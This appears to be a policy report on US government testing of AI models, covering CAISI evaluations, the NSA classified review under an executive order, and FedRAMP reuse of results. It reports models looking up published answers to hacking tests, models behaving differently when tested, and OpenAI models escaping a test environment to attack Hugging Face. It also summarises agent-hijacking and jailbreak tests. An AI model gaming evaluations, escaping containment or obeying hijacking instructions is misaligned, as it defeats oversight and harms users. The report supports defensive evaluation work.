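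The Energy Department employs the specialists needed to test AI models for nuclear risks, but since June no public presidential directive has required it to do so. CAISI's July report contains no nuclear results.

For biology, CAISSI protects sensitive information more crudely. It keeps its questions private and measures whether a model complies and how much relevant detail it gives, but not whether the answer is accurate. GLM-5.2 answered more of these questions than the American models did, and in more detail. This is a fair test of its safeguards but weak evidence about whether it could help anyone make a pathogen, because a detailed answer scores equally well whether it is right or wrong.

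### Feedback and retesting

After the tests, CAISI reports problems to the developer. The best-documented case is from 2025, when it found two security flaws in an OpenAI agent, a model that carries out tasks on a user's behalf. CyberScoop reports that OpenAI's engineers at first thought other protections made the flaws useless to an attacker. CAISI's researchers then combined the flaws with a hijacking technique and took over another user's agent about half the time. LLMBase reports that OpenAI fixed the problem within one business day.

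A conventional security team reviewing the software and an AI team reviewing the model might both have missed the danger, which came from combining the two. The 50% figure also understates the attack's reliability, because an attacker can try more than once. If attempts were independent, the chance of at least one success in four would be about 94%. NIST recommends accounting for repeated attempts for this reason, and also adapting the attacks to each new system.

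Fixed tests can make a model look safer than it is. In July, CAISI tried 31 publicly known hijacking attacks on GLM-5.2, using simulated emails, calendar entries and documents, and none of them worked. It also used an automated system that searches for new attacks suited to each model. GLM-5.2 resisted these attacks better than other open-weight models but worse than the American closed models. According to NIST, CAISI has also worked with the company Gray Swan and several developers on data from a large public competition in which people tried to hijack AI agents.

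A model may need testing again after release because new attacks have appeared, or because the developer has loosened a filter or changed the tools since the first evaluation. The agreements cover testing after release, and the July report includes some of it, since the versions of Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 in the safeguard tests were already on sale. The developers of those models can still correct a fault for all users at once, but Z.ai can't do that for copies of GLM-5.2 that people have already downloaded.

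### Results of the published tests

CAISI's September 2025 evaluation of DeepSeek covered more than dangerous capabilities. It compared three DeepSeek models with four American ones, including GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4, on 19 benchmarks, according to CADE's *US evaluation finds security and performance gaps in DeepSeek AI models*. The American models did better on nearly all of them, with the largest gaps in software engineering and cybersecurity. Digital Watch's *US AI models outperform Chinese rival DeepSeek* reports that the DeepSeek models were also much easier to hijack and to jailbreak (talk out of their safeguards), and that they repeated inaccurate Chinese Communist Party narratives four times as often as the American models.

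NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* covers three DeepSeek models. One of them, R1, was eight months old by then, so its scores made DeepSeek look further behind than it was. The evaluation also lists cost and adoption among the areas where DeepSeek lagged. These matter for competition with China, which is part of CAISI's brief, but have little to do with whether a model is dangerous.

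The newest evaluation of a named model that CAISSI has published is from 23 July 2026. It covers Kimi K3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot, and CAISSI carried it out with its British counterpart. The testers turned off the filters on the American models to measure their full ability. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* gives the results:

| Measure | Leading US models | Kimi K3 | GLM-5.2 |
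|---|---|---|---|
| Average ExploitBench score | 76.2% | 32.2% | 24.4% |
| ExploitBench tasks with full control of the target, out of 41 | 20 | 0 | 0 |
| Average steps completed in a simulated network attack, out of 32 | 28.5 | 17 | 11 |

The simulated attack takes place on a company network of about 20 machines and would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. Kimi K3 completed all 32 steps in one of ten attempts, with a budget of 100 million tokens. Its safeguards didn't block the offensive work. The testers concluded that it could attack small, weakly defended company networks by itself if someone directed it and gave it a way in. Its average of 17 steps is a poor guide to this ability because an attacker may need only one success.

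GLM-5.2 scored 24.4% on ExploitBench here but 21.4% in CAISI's own report two weeks earlier. The difference is well outside the stated margin of error, probably because the set-ups differed. It hardly affects the comparison with the American models, but it could matter a great deal if a fixed score triggered a government rule.

DualChem, Scale AI's chemistry benchmark from October 2026, is the first produced under a research agreement that Scale and CAISSI announced in February 2025. The government chose the subject. Experts selected the 600 questions, on topics such as designing and synthesising molecules, and evaluators with doctoral-level knowledge reviewed them. The models' average accuracy was about 50%. FedScoop reports that Scale wanted to know how much a novice gains from a model, but accuracy measures only part of that. A novice may not be able to tell which answers are right, while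 a trained chemist could discard the errors and use the rest.

The models' danger ratings for the questions also differed significantly from the experts' ratings. A developer that let a model decide which questions to block would therefore miss some that worried chemists and block others that did not. Scale's head of policy, Max Fenkell, said the company could build similar tests for any subject the government cared about, but that the government had to analyse the results and make the policy decisions.

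### Limits of the tests

A model can score highly on a test without having the skill being tested. NIST found that GPT-5 and an earlier OpenAI model, o3, had solved some hacking puzzles by searching the internet for published solutions. Models may also behave differently when they recognise that they are being tested. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, which introduced a draft guide open for comment until March 2026, says that consistent practices for valid and reproducible evaluations "are only beginning to emerge".

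Old tests also become too easy. All five models in the main results of the July report scored between 97% and 100% on one set of advanced school mathematics problems, so the set could no longer distinguish between them. *Interpreting Dual-Use Biology Benchmarks for Frontier AI* (Ellison, Lee and colleagues, 2026) reports the same problem in tests that matter more for safety, with evaluators no longer learning anything new about the models from many dual-use biology tasks. The recent gains were in difficult tasks that may be more relevant to real-world risks, which is a reason to write harder tests rather than conclude that progress has stopped.

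Even a valid capability test can't predict how much harm a model will do, because that depends partly on who uses it and how well the targets protect themselves. In a study by Scale AI, non-experts who used AI models did better on nearly all of a set of biology tasks than people who had only the internet, and on several benchmarks they beat specialists. Nearly 90% reported no meaningful difficulty in getting sensitive information despite the models' safeguards. But the participants worked entirely on screen. Causing an outbreak would also require materials, practical laboratory skill and intent, and no score measures all of these. Kimi K3 succeeded once in a simulated network attack, but no defenders were trying to stop it.

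None of these tests covers the benefits office's or the planning staff's own system. NIST's *The TEVV-Athlon Framework for Evaluating AI Systems* (2026), which introduced a draft open for comment until October, states that requirements and methods vary significantly between applications. For example, CAISSI tests hijacking with invented emails, calendars and documents, but the benefits office would let the model read scanned letters from claimants and perhaps change their records. A model that followed none of the hostile instructions in CAISSI's simulated inbox might still follow one in a claimant's letter, and CAISSI would have no way of finding out.

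## How does the classified review of the most capable models work?

CAISI's pre-release tests are mostly unclassified and depend on agreements with individual developers. Executive Order 14409, which President Trump signed on 2 June 2026, added a classified review for models that are exceptionally good at hacking. The order's instructions for setting up this review are public. Officials have not published the rules they then wrote, so most of what outsiders know about those rules comes from unnamed people in government and industry.

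### What section 3 of the order provides

Section 3 of the White House's published order put three officials in charge: the Treasury Secretary, the Secretary of War (through the NSA director) and the Secretary of Homeland Security (through the CISA director). They had 60 days to produce a classified benchmark and a voluntary framework for developers. They had to consult the White House chief of staff (through the National Cyber Director), the president's science adviser and the Commerce Secretary (through the director of NIST). CAISI, which is part of NIST, may have had some influence at this stage, although the order does not mention it.

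The benchmark in clause (a) measures only "advanced cyber capabilities", so a model would not qualify just because it could help someone make a pathogen. The officials choose a threshold, and a model above it becomes a "covered frontier model". The NSA director makes that determination after consulting the National Cyber Director, the science adviser, the CISA director and, where appropriate, others from the Department of War. The Treasury and Commerce help build the benchmark but have no guaranteed say in the determination.

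The clause is loosely drafted. "Such a determination" follows a sentence about setting the threshold, so it could mean deciding where the threshold is, which models cross it, or both. Defense One's *NSA wants access to 'all' AI models, top official says* takes it to mean deciding which models qualify. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) takes it to mean both. Budd also found in the clause a power to decide when to share assessments with developers, but the text says only that sharing happens "as appropriate". The NSA director probably has the final say on all three matters, since the clause names nobody else.

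The order contains no public threshold, so a developer can't tell from the order whether its next model will qualify. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) lists the missing definition among the points Congress might want to examine.

Clause (b) describes the voluntary framework, through which a developer can do three things:

- ask the government whether a model under development is a covered frontier model,
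- give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before the developer plans to release it to "other trusted partners", and
- work with the government to choose those partners.

Confidentiality, cybersecurity, intellectual-property and nondisclosure requirements apply to the government's access, along with protections against insiders who might leak or steal the model.

The order counts the 30 days back from a model's release to trusted partners. Many press accounts, including *'Baffling': White House won't publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (Forlini, 2026), count them back from public release instead. Suppose a developer wants its partners to have a model on 1 March. Government access could begin on 30 January. If the partners then need six weeks to find and repair flaws in their own software, the public gets the model in mid-April, more than ten weeks after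 officials first saw it. The order sets no length for the partner stage and no minimum for the government's stage. It also doesn't specify what happens if officials haven't finished by day 30.

The order's only criteria for trusted partners are that they "promote secure innovation" and strengthen the cybersecurity of critical infrastructure. It separately directs Homeland Security to help federal agencies, state and local authorities, and operators such as rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get cybersecurity tools, including covered frontier models where appropriate. The aim seems to be to give defenders time to fix their systems before attackers can use the same model. The benefits office might get early access on these grounds to protect its network, but it would have no obvious claim to it for drafting letters.

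Under clause (c), section 3 does not authorise a mandatory licence, preclearance or permit for new models. The clause applies only to section 3, so it does not restrict the government's other legal powers. The order also creates no rights that anyone can enforce in court, so a developer that objected to NSA's finding could not use the order as grounds to sue.

Christopher Koopman, who heads the Abundance Institute, a technology policy group, doubts that the scheme is fully voluntary. "You can't decline the label," he wrote in a post quoted in Breaking Defense's *Trump executive order on AI gives central role to NSA*. He is right about the text, which requires a developer's consent for access but not for designation. But NSA can't benchmark a model it can't run, so a developer that refused access could probably keep an unreleased model from being labelled until it went on sale. The order attaches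 no duty or penalty to the label, which would start to matter if customers or other agencies treated it as a warning or a seal of approval.

An earlier draft set a review period of 90 days, but Trump rejected it hours before a planned signing in May, saying he did not want to endanger the American lead over China. David Sacks, who reportedly led the opposition to that draft, called the cut to 30 days "a game changer" because companies could now comply without delaying releases. They can avoid delays only if they can give officials a nearly finished model while still running their own final tests. The Congressional Research Service warns that 30 days may be too short to identify some risks, that major developers may decline to take part, and that the criteria for covered models may be too narrow.

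### Two cases before the framework existed

Within a month of signing the order, the administration had intervened against both Anthropic and OpenAI. Neither case went through the procedure in section 3, although commentators often discuss them together with the order.

The Anthropic case began on 12 June, when Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, at Trump's direction, called Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, about a security problem in the company's newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Axios' *How the world's top AI models were revived* (2026) gives a US official's account of the call. Lutnick said that Anthropic had to resolve the problem fast and would receive a letter imposing export controls. Amodei read the letter, realised that the company would have to take the models offline, and called back that night, when Lutnick told him that this was the goal.

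The controls barred foreign nationals from using the models, according to Semafor's *White House limits OpenAI model release*. Anthropic presumably had no quick way to check every user's nationality, which would explain why Americans lost access too. Even parts of the NSA lost access to Mythos 5. Anthropic sent engineers to Washington, and several agencies worked with the company for about three weeks. The shutdown lasted 19 days, according to De Mooy's *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* (2026).

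Amazon had warned about the weakness, and the US official said the government then ran its own tests. Cybersecurity experts later wrote in an open letter that other leading models had the same weakness. If they were right, the government removed one company's product for a fault that its competitors' models shared. Applying a common benchmark to every leading model is meant to prevent such inconsistency.

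The suspension was a compulsory measure under export-control law and applied to models already on sale, whereas Section 3 sets up a voluntary review before release. The framework was still seven weeks from completion at the time, and there is no public finding by the NSA director that the models were covered. The Congressional Research Service treats the suspension as one of the administration's other approaches. The suspension still affects how voluntary the framework is, because a developer considering refusing a review knows that Commerce forced a competitor's best models off the market in June.

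The OpenAI case looks much more like section 3. In late June, two White House offices, the Office of the National Cyber Director and the Office of Science and Technology Policy, asked OpenAI to release GPT-5.6 only to a small group of government-approved partners at first. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) describes this as the first time the US government had asked an American AI company to restrict a launch in advance. OpenAI complied and made the model generally available on 9 July, about two weeks later.

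The order sets out the same sequence, in which selected partners get the model before the public. But the framework was unfinished, and the request came from two offices that have only a consulting role under section 3, so the rollout was probably an improvised trial of the procedure. Nobody outside could tell when the review period had started or what would have extended it. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said that the company made "many changes" during its talks with officials but gave no details (Smillie, 2026, *Altman says OpenAI made 'many changes' during talks with U.S*). Outsiders therefore can't judge whether the two weeks made the model safer or only delayed its release.

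The choice of partners was just as opaque. About 100 organisations were on the approved list by August, according to De Mooy, but the government had published no criteria for joining it. In the spring, before the order, the White House had opposed Anthropic's plan to expand access to the first version of Mythos from roughly 50 companies to 120, on security grounds. Platformer's *The Trump administration's AI doomer moment* reports that the White House also worried whether Anthropic had enough computing power left to serve government customers, which Anthropic said it had. A government that helps choose trusted partners may therefore have its own reasons, as a customer, to keep the list short.

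Google said on 21 July that it had given the government access to its 3.5 Flash Cyber model before release. Forlini mentions no restriction on the launch.

### The unpublished framework

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google commented on a draft of the framework in July. Altman went to Washington shortly before the deadline to brief officials on OpenAI's latest model and was due to meet Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Lutnick, according to Semafor's *OpenAI's Altman returns to DC ahead of crucial deadline*. On 3 August, an unnamed White House official said that the framework "was complete by the deadline" of 1 August.

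The next day, the White House briefed Google, OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta, Microsoft, Nvidia and some smaller companies. Semafor's *White House silent on public release of its AI framework* reported that the leading developers had not seen the details in advance and that the framework would probably mirror reviews already under way. Nolan (2026) reported in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy* that the companies at the meeting agreed to the arrangement. A source told Nolan that only a handful of companies were in the room when officials discussed the framework itself.

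Officials do not plan to publish the framework, even though the order classifies the benchmark but not the framework. A White House official told Axios in *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026) that being unclassified "doesn't mean we are going to broadcast them to everyone". Allied governments are also uninformed about the framework. According to Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026), it was unclear whether any foreign government could become a trusted partner.

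People who attended the briefings described some of the contents to reporters. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) has the fullest account. The table shows these reports alongside the order.

| Point | Text of the order | Reported contents of the framework |
|---|---|---|
| Models covered | Those above a classified threshold of cyber capability | Closed models with "state-of-the-art" capabilities and national security risks, neither of which it clearly defines |
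| Open-weight models | No exemption | Excluded for now |
| Who decides | NSA director designates covered models after consulting others | Officials from several offices take part in the review |
| Version to submit | Models "under development" may qualify | As close to public release as possible |
| Protection of the model | Confidentiality, cybersecurity and insider-risk requirements | High-security storage, detailed access logs and limits on employees' access |

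The reported definition seems broader than the order in that "national security risks" could include biology or chemistry as well as hacking, but it leaves out open-weight models. This exemption comes from the framework, although some accounts attribute it to the order. The framework reportedly also states that nothing in it restricts open models after their release. Officials could reverse the exemption without amending the order, and Mitchell (2026) reported in *SCOOP* that they had told companies they were considering doing so.

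Nolan points out that the exemption keeps the Chinese models that worry Washington most out of the review. This probably matters little in practice, since Alibaba or DeepSeek would hardly volunteer an unreleased model to NSA, and CAISSI can download their models once they are public. The exemption affects American open-weight developers more. They avoid the delay, but some fear that customers will prefer closed models that seem to have government approval. Martijn Rasser of the Special Competitive Studies Project, a think tank, complains in TechCentral.ie that a voluntary scheme for closed models alone "concentrates the uncertainty" on a handful of companies. Both complaints could be true, because nobody yet knows whether customers will treat a review as a burden or an endorsement.

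The limits on employees' access are ambiguous. Nolan takes them to mean that the developer's own staff would have restricted use of the model while the government tested it. Such a rule would address a real danger, because a model can do damage before any customer has it. In July, OpenAI models escaped a closed test environment and attacked the AI platform Hugging Face, carrying out 17,600 hacking actions in about four days, and an unreleased model was involved. But if companies submit only nearly finished models, the restriction begins after months of internal use, when much of the danger has passed or the damage has already been done.

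Evaluators who wait for a nearly finished model can test something close to what partners and customers will receive, with its final safeguards. But if they find a serious problem, the developer will have little time for new training before the planned release and will be tempted to add a filter instead. Sacks's promise of reviews without delays also looks doubtful if the reviews start this late.

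### What officials and companies have disclosed since

Later in August, NSA's deputy director, Tim Kosiba, told a conference in Bethesda, Maryland, "We want access to all the models." He said many conversations were taking place with frontier companies, but he didn't name the companies or say whether NSA had received any unreleased model. Defense One notes that "access" might mean using a model through the company's own service, running it inside a government environment, or receiving it for security tests of classified networks. The remark is good evidence of what NSA wants, but it doesn't establish that the voluntary programme was running.

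The first confirmed review after the framework's completion was of OpenAI's Astra, the first model the company had rated "critical" for cyber capability under its own safety rules. Altman confirmed in early September that the administration had reviewed it. He told Axios that the process was voluntary, "But we of course did it" (*Altman raises stakes on government scrutiny as AI advances*, 2026). He also called it productive and spoke of working closely with the safety institutes in the United States and Britain, which suggests that CAISSI took part. It is not public whether NSA ran its classified benchmark on Astra or what it found. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reported that neither the companies nor the administration have to disclose results or even participation.

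The Super Intelligence Force may change the arrangements again. Hindustan Times' *US intelligence chief Jay Clayton named Trump's AI czar* reports that the charter lets the White House extend the force's work beyond 120 days or transfer its functions to an agency. Officials cited in the article expect industry to remain mainly responsible for managing AI risks.

A dispute over encryption in December revealed more about NSA's role. Anthropic, OpenAI and, to a lesser extent, Google had told NSA and CAISSI that they were making unexpectedly fast progress on mathematics that could help break encryption. The companies had not broken it but thought they plausibly could with enough computing power. *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026) reports that the administration asked them to pause this work, partly because it feared China would steal it, and that it is unclear whether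 all of them did. On 2 December, NSA publicly urged agencies with national security systems to move to encryption that can withstand quantum computers. NSA and two other federal bodies said the AI advances posed no "immediate and widespread threat", according to CBS News' *NSA urges agencies to strengthen defenses*.

VandeHei also reports that NSA scrutinises unreleased models more thoroughly than the public knew and occasionally slows them, and that the administration has "rejected or pulled back several models". The story, from 6 December, does not name the models or the officials behind this claim, or connect the practice to Executive Order 14409. The request to pause research clearly goes beyond section 3, which covers access to models shortly before release, not what companies may study. The rejections are harder to classify because clause (c) rules out using section 3 as a licensing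 power, so officials must have persuaded the companies, relied on another law, or exceeded the order. If the report is accurate, the written framework covers only part of what the government does.

### How much needs to be secret?

According to Mitchell, officials have defended the secrecy by citing national security and the fact that the framework is still changing. The security argument is strong for the benchmark itself. NSA, like CAISSI, has to keep its test tasks out of training data. Hostile governments would also learn from published tasks which targets and techniques NSA considers most important. The Congressional Research Service adds that federal files containing sensitive model details and cyber-threat data could attract attackers.

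The critics largely accept that some details of the tests should stay secret. Homeland Security News Wire's *The White House's Secret AI Testing Framework Threatens Trust and Innovation* agrees that evaluations should not release information that helps attackers, and De Mooy concedes that some technical detail should be classified. Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute says the benchmark may need protection but sees "no good reason to hide how the program works". The disagreement is therefore mostly about the rules around the test, such as who qualifies, how long a review can last and who may become a partner.

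De Mooy wants a developer to be able to predict, before training ends, whether a model will face review, and points to export controls as an example. The government has long published export control thresholds, such as the length of an encryption key or the performance of a chip, so that companies know when the rules apply to them, while keeping its assessment methods secret.

The comparison only partly works. Anyone who counts the bits in an encryption key gets the same answer, but hacking scores vary with the test set-up, as GLM-5.2's two ExploitBench results did. Developers also can't know a model's score before it exists. The computing power used in training is easier to predict, and an earlier federal threshold was set at 10²⁶ operations. But De Mooy treats such a number as a first screen, because later training can add dangerous abilities with little extra computing. A public screen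 followed by a classified test seems workable, since developers would know that a review was likely without learning what was in it.

Her remaining proposals would reveal nothing about hacking techniques. She wants a maximum review period, written reasons for each decision, a right of appeal to another authority, and yearly figures on the number, length and outcome of reviews. Her hardest proposal to accept is automatic release when the review period ends, since officials might discover a grave problem on day 29. The government could still stop the model under her plan, but it would have to name the law it was using, and it had such a law for Anthropic in June.

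Homeland Security News Wire raises a more basic objection, that an evaluation is useful because someone independent tells the public whether the developer's safety claims are sound. A secret evaluation cannot do this, and people may suspect that a company passed or failed because of its political connections. This overstates the case a little, because a secret review can make a model safer if the developer fixes what the testers find, and the order's declared aim is security more than public trust. But a secret review gives the benefits office no evidence to use. If the office buys a reviewed model and something goes wrong, it can't tell whether NSA overlooked the fault, accepted it or never tested for it.

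The argument that the framework is still changing is much weaker, because agencies routinely amend published rules. Secrecy is also a poor fit for a voluntary scheme, because a company that officials did not brief has to decide whether to join without reading the terms. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations called the decision "baffling". Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, sees a "de facto licensing regime" emerging, and VandeHei's December report makes this view harder to dismiss.

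Several people and groups have tried to open the process. Sam Hammond of the Foundation for American Innovation filed a freedom-of-information request for the framework, arguing that final agency decisions are ordinary public records. The request has a reasonable basis because the order does not classify the framework, though officials could still withhold classified passages. The Center for Democracy and Technology, a civil liberties group, wrote to the White House asking it to release the framework. Representative Lori Trahan, a Democrat, is a sponsor of the bipartisan FRONTIER Act, which would put oversight of frontier AI under civilian leadership. She argues that oversight belongs where people can see and question it.

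### NSA's double role and the case for outside assessors

Publishing the rules would not settle who checks NSA's judgement. The Federation of American Scientists objected in October that the NSA director both sets the standard for a covered frontier model and decides which models meet it. No outside expert is in a position to notice a flaw in the benchmark. A benchmark that is too hard to meet would release a dangerous model to partners without a review, while one that is too easy to meet would delay harmless models.

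NSA's defenders point to its expertise in breaking codes and finding weaknesses in networks. Much of what it knows is too secret to share widely. VandeHei calls it the only federal agency with the skills and staff to attack-test leading models. "Only" is too strong, since CAISSI has published work on exploits and network attacks, but CAISSI's budget is small, so a civilian office is unlikely to be able to take over the classified work soon. The order also requires the NSA director to consult other officials, but most of them helped design the benchmark or work for the same White House, and the director doesn't have to follow their advice.

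Even experts need someone else to check their tests, because an expert can design a poor test and then have trouble seeing what is wrong with it. NSA also wants to use the models it judges, which is another reason for a check.

The Federation proposes that the Department of War appoint outside assessors from among the federally funded research and development centres. These are private or university-run institutions that work for the government under long-term agreements. It names four candidates:

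- MITRE's National Security Engineering Center,
- the Center for Communications and Computing at the Institute for Defense Analyses,
- MIT Lincoln Laboratory, and
- the Software Engineering Institute at Carnegie Mellon University.

All four have worked on AI or cybersecurity and already have relationships with the agencies that section 3 puts in charge. Their agreements restrict outside work, so they don't depend on money from the developers whose models they would assess. Federal officials with security clearances would still make the final decision. The Federation also wants NIST, after consulting NSA and CISA, to publish criteria for trusted partners based on the functions an organisation performs.

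These centres would be more independent of the companies than the auditors under the September Accord, whom the companies will hire. But a centre that relies on defence contracts may hesitate to tell NSA, the Department of War's most powerful intelligence agency, that its benchmark is wrong. The proposal would be stronger if the assessors also reported to someone outside the department, such as the congressional intelligence committees.

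The Federation admits that an extra assessor takes time and money, but considers this manageable because the centres already have contracts, secure buildings and trained staff. Those resources reduce the expense more than the delay. Thirty days is short for one thorough evaluation of a new model, and a second evaluation after the first could easily use up the whole period. The centres could avoid most of this delay by examining the benchmark before any model arrives, checking whether it measures hacking ability reliably, whether different testers get the same score and whether the threshold makes sense. During the 30 days they would then need only to repeat a sample of NSA's tests, or look closely at models that scored near the threshold.

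## Which results can one agency take over from another?

The benefits office could use very little of NSA's classified results, even if NSA shared them. Those results would describe how well a nearly finished model can hack, but the office needs to know whether the product its staff use reads claimants' letters correctly and keeps them private. A result carries over only while what the testers examined stays the same. Different kinds of results depend on different parts of a system, so a change that invalidates one result may not affect another.

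| Result | What has to stay the same | Change that voids it |
|---|---|---|
| Raw capability | The weights | New weights, including extra training of the old ones |
| Safeguards | Trained refusals, filters and the customer's settings | Altered refusals or filters |
| Hosting security | The cloud service and the agency's configuration of it | A move to another cloud |
| Accuracy on a task | The model, its instructions and the kind of data | Other data |
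| Behaviour with tools | The model, its tools and what it may do with them | Wider permissions |

New weights void more results than any other change. The capability, accuracy and tool results no longer hold, nor does any finding about refusals that the model learned in training. Most of the hosting result still holds, because a data centre's locks, logs and encryption don't depend on which model runs there. Moving the model to another cloud has roughly the opposite effect. If the planning staff installs the benefits office's model on a classified network, the capability results still hold, but someone has to assess the hosting again.

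Alarming results carry over more easily than reassuring ones. If testers find that a model can write a working exploit, giving it better tools won't change that. But if they find that it can't, better tools or a bigger budget could overturn the finding without any change to the weights. Similarly, when a trick gets past the safeguards in one department's product, every other department has good reason to try it, but a trick that fails there may still work on another product.

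Accuracy is the easiest result to misuse, because it is usually reported as a single number. Suppose a pensions office finds that a model reads the right income figure from 98% of typed forms and 80% of handwritten ones. If a tenth of the office's forms are handwritten, the model gets 96.2% right overall. In a benefits office where half the forms are handwritten, the same model would get 89%. The separate figures for typed and handwritten forms carry over better than the average, at least if the handwriting is similar. An agency that wants others to reuse its results should therefore report the separate figures.

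If agencies applied the rule literally, they could reuse almost no results, because cloud companies constantly patch their servers and developers keep adjusting their filters. Someone has to decide which changes matter, and the US government has an established system for doing this in cloud security.

### FedRAMP and its legal presumption

The Federal Risk and Authorization Management Program (FedRAMP), part of the General Services Administration (GSA), exists so that agencies don't each have to inspect the same cloud service. The seller assembles evidence about the service's security, and any agency can use the results of a single assessment of that evidence.

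The U.S. Code's *Roles and responsibilities of agencies*, which Congress enacted in late 2022, requires an agency to check whether a service already has FedRAMP approval and, as far as practicable, use the existing assessment. The agency must presume that assessment is adequate when it decides whether to authorize its own system. But it remains responsible for information security in the systems it runs, and its head can add requirements where there is a "demonstrable need". An agency that finds the evidence wholly or substantially deficient must record why. The provision expires on 23 December 2027 unless Congress extends it.

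FedRAMP's Consolidated Rules for 2026, released in June, forbid agencies to require further material from a certified service unless the agency's head or a delegate finds a demonstrable need and notifies FedRAMP (FedRAMP, 2026). Agencies can still ask questions about the existing evidence. Read literally, the rule could stop the benefits office from demanding a developer's accuracy figures. It probably isn't meant to, since its title refers to security requirements and a note ties it to the legal presumption. The full ruleset becomes mandatory on 1 January 2027, according to FedRAMP's *Important Dates for the Consolidated Rules for 2026*, but the grace period for the agency rules ended on 4 July 2026.

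Each agency must still complete an authorization to operate for the system it builds around the service. FedRAMP used to call its own approval an "authorization" too, but switched to "certification" to avoid confusing the two, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *FedRAMP Releases Its Consolidated Rules for 2026* (2026). FedRAMP also replaced its Low, Moderate and High levels with four classes. It equates Class B with Low and Class C with Moderate. Class A is a pilot class, and agencies shouldn't rely on it for more than 12 months unless the provider is seeking a higher class. Class D is for the most sensitive systems.

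A service can change after it is certified, so providers issue regular reports. Agencies should read them to see whether any change affects the risk they accepted. If an official is concerned enough by a report to consider withdrawing an authorization, the agency must tell FedRAMP. There is no equivalent process for changes in a model's answers.

### The faster route

FedRAMP's newer certification path, 20x, relies on security evidence that is easier to measure and reuse. The older path, Rev5, usually requires an agency to sponsor the service. FedRAMP announced in *Propelling Change* (2026) that 20x was no longer a pilot and that applications for new Rev5 certifications would end on 11 June 2027. Agencies may insist on one path only if they have a demonstrable need. Applications for 20x Classes B and C opened on 31 August, and FedRAMP (2026) announced the first full Class C certification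 on 2 November. In October, requirements for a Class D pilot were still open for comment.

AI services got priority in August 2025, when 20x was still a pilot. FedRAMP (2025) offered it to conversational AI services for routine use by federal workers if they met five criteria:

- business features such as single sign-on and access based on a user's role,
- a guarantee that customers' data stays separate and that what a model learns from it stays in the customer's environment unless the customer agrees otherwise,
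- demand from at least five large agencies, or a recommendation from the council of federal chief information officers,
- availability through a GSA purchasing schedule, and
- the ability to meet the 20x requirements within two months.

ChatGPT Enterprise was the first service on the list. OpenAI planned to complete the Low level by early November 2025. In April 2026, OpenAI (2026) announced approval at the Moderate level for ChatGPT Enterprise and for the interface that lets agencies build its models into their own software. Agencies can review the existing evidence in an online portal instead of starting over, though OpenAI notes that each agency still makes its own authorization decision. The priority given to listed services probably matters less now that any provider can apply through 20x.

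### Reciprocity in practice

Even when the law makes an agency start from another's assessment, officials may still not trust it. Greg Barbaccia, the federal chief information officer, said in 2025 that he was trying to change "cultural things" so that agencies would reuse each other's work. "We need to trust one another," he told an audience (Federal News Network, *CIO council building list of ‘top-tier’ services amid FedRAMP reforms*, 2025). The 2026 restrictions on extra demands look like a response to the same reluctance.

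It has become harder to tell whether the restrictions are working, because on 17 July 2026 FedRAMP stopped showing in its public Marketplace how often agencies reuse each certification. Outsiders can no longer count reuse, though FedRAMP should still be able to, because agencies must send it a copy of each authorization letter.

Agencies can also rely too much on certification by making it a condition of bidding. The Department of Veterans Affairs' *FedRAMP and Cloud Procurement Clarification* (28 July 2026) tells officials not to state or imply in purchasing documents that a company needs an existing certification to compete for or win a contract. The security requirements still apply. This seems sensible for AI, because limiting bids to certified services would favour the few developers certified early, whether or not their models were the best for the job.

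### What the Defense Department adds

The Department of War, called the Department of Defense in most of the relevant documents, treats a civilian certification as a starting point. Its Defense Information Systems Agency (DISA) sorts cloud services into impact levels by the sensitivity of the data they hold. The levels are 2, 4, 5 and 6, because DISA merged levels 1 and 3 into adjacent ones. DISA's *Cloud Service Provider (CSP) Security Requirements Guide (SRG)* (2025) applies to data up to Secret, and separate policies cover data classified above Secret.

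Knox Systems' *DoD Cloud Computing SRG* (2026) gives the requirements at each level and reports that DISA's current edition dates from December 2025. Knox sells a hosting platform to companies seeking these approvals, so it has an interest in making the process look difficult. But its outline of the levels is consistent with DISA's.

| Impact level | Data | What the Department adds to a civilian certification |
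|---|---|---|
| 2 | Unclassified information without special controls | Nothing for services at Moderate, which a standing authorization covers |
| 4 | Controlled unclassified information, which is sensitive but not secret | Extra security controls, a connection through a Department gateway, and a provisional authorization from DISA |
| 5 | More sensitive controlled information and unclassified national security systems | A High civilian baseline, stricter controls than level 4, and a provisional authorization |
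| 6 | Classified information up to Secret | Dedicated infrastructure in classified facilities, on classified networks only |

Level 2 comes closest to full reciprocity. HSToday's *DISA Streamlines Approach to Cloud Authorizations* describes a blanket authorization that lets military users put level 2 data on any FedRAMP Moderate service without separate written approval. A 2025 list on the Department of Defense's Cyber Exchange website marks the authorization as ongoing. The Department's *Cybersecurity Reciprocity Playbook* (2024) allows a level 2 cloud to also serve commercial customers and the public. Knox claims that even level 2 requires physical separation from customers outside government, but the playbook is the better authority.

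Above level 2, the Department adds requirements it calls FedRAMP+. These include further controls, stricter values for some settings that the civilian rules already cover, and rules about separating data and connecting to military networks. An outside assessor checks both the civilian controls and the additions, and DISA reviews the results. If satisfied, DISA issues a provisional authorization, which makes the service eligible for the Department's work. The official responsible for the mission system then decides separately whether to approve a particular use.

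A civilian certification would probably save a lot of work for the military personnel office that drafts leave letters. Personnel records are usually controlled information, so the office's system would be at level 4, and the assessor could build on the existing evidence. The planning staff would gain much less because its classified plans need at least level 6. The model runs on different infrastructure at that level, so most of the evidence about the civilian cloud would cover systems that don't handle the staff's data.

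### Why the machinery stops at hosting

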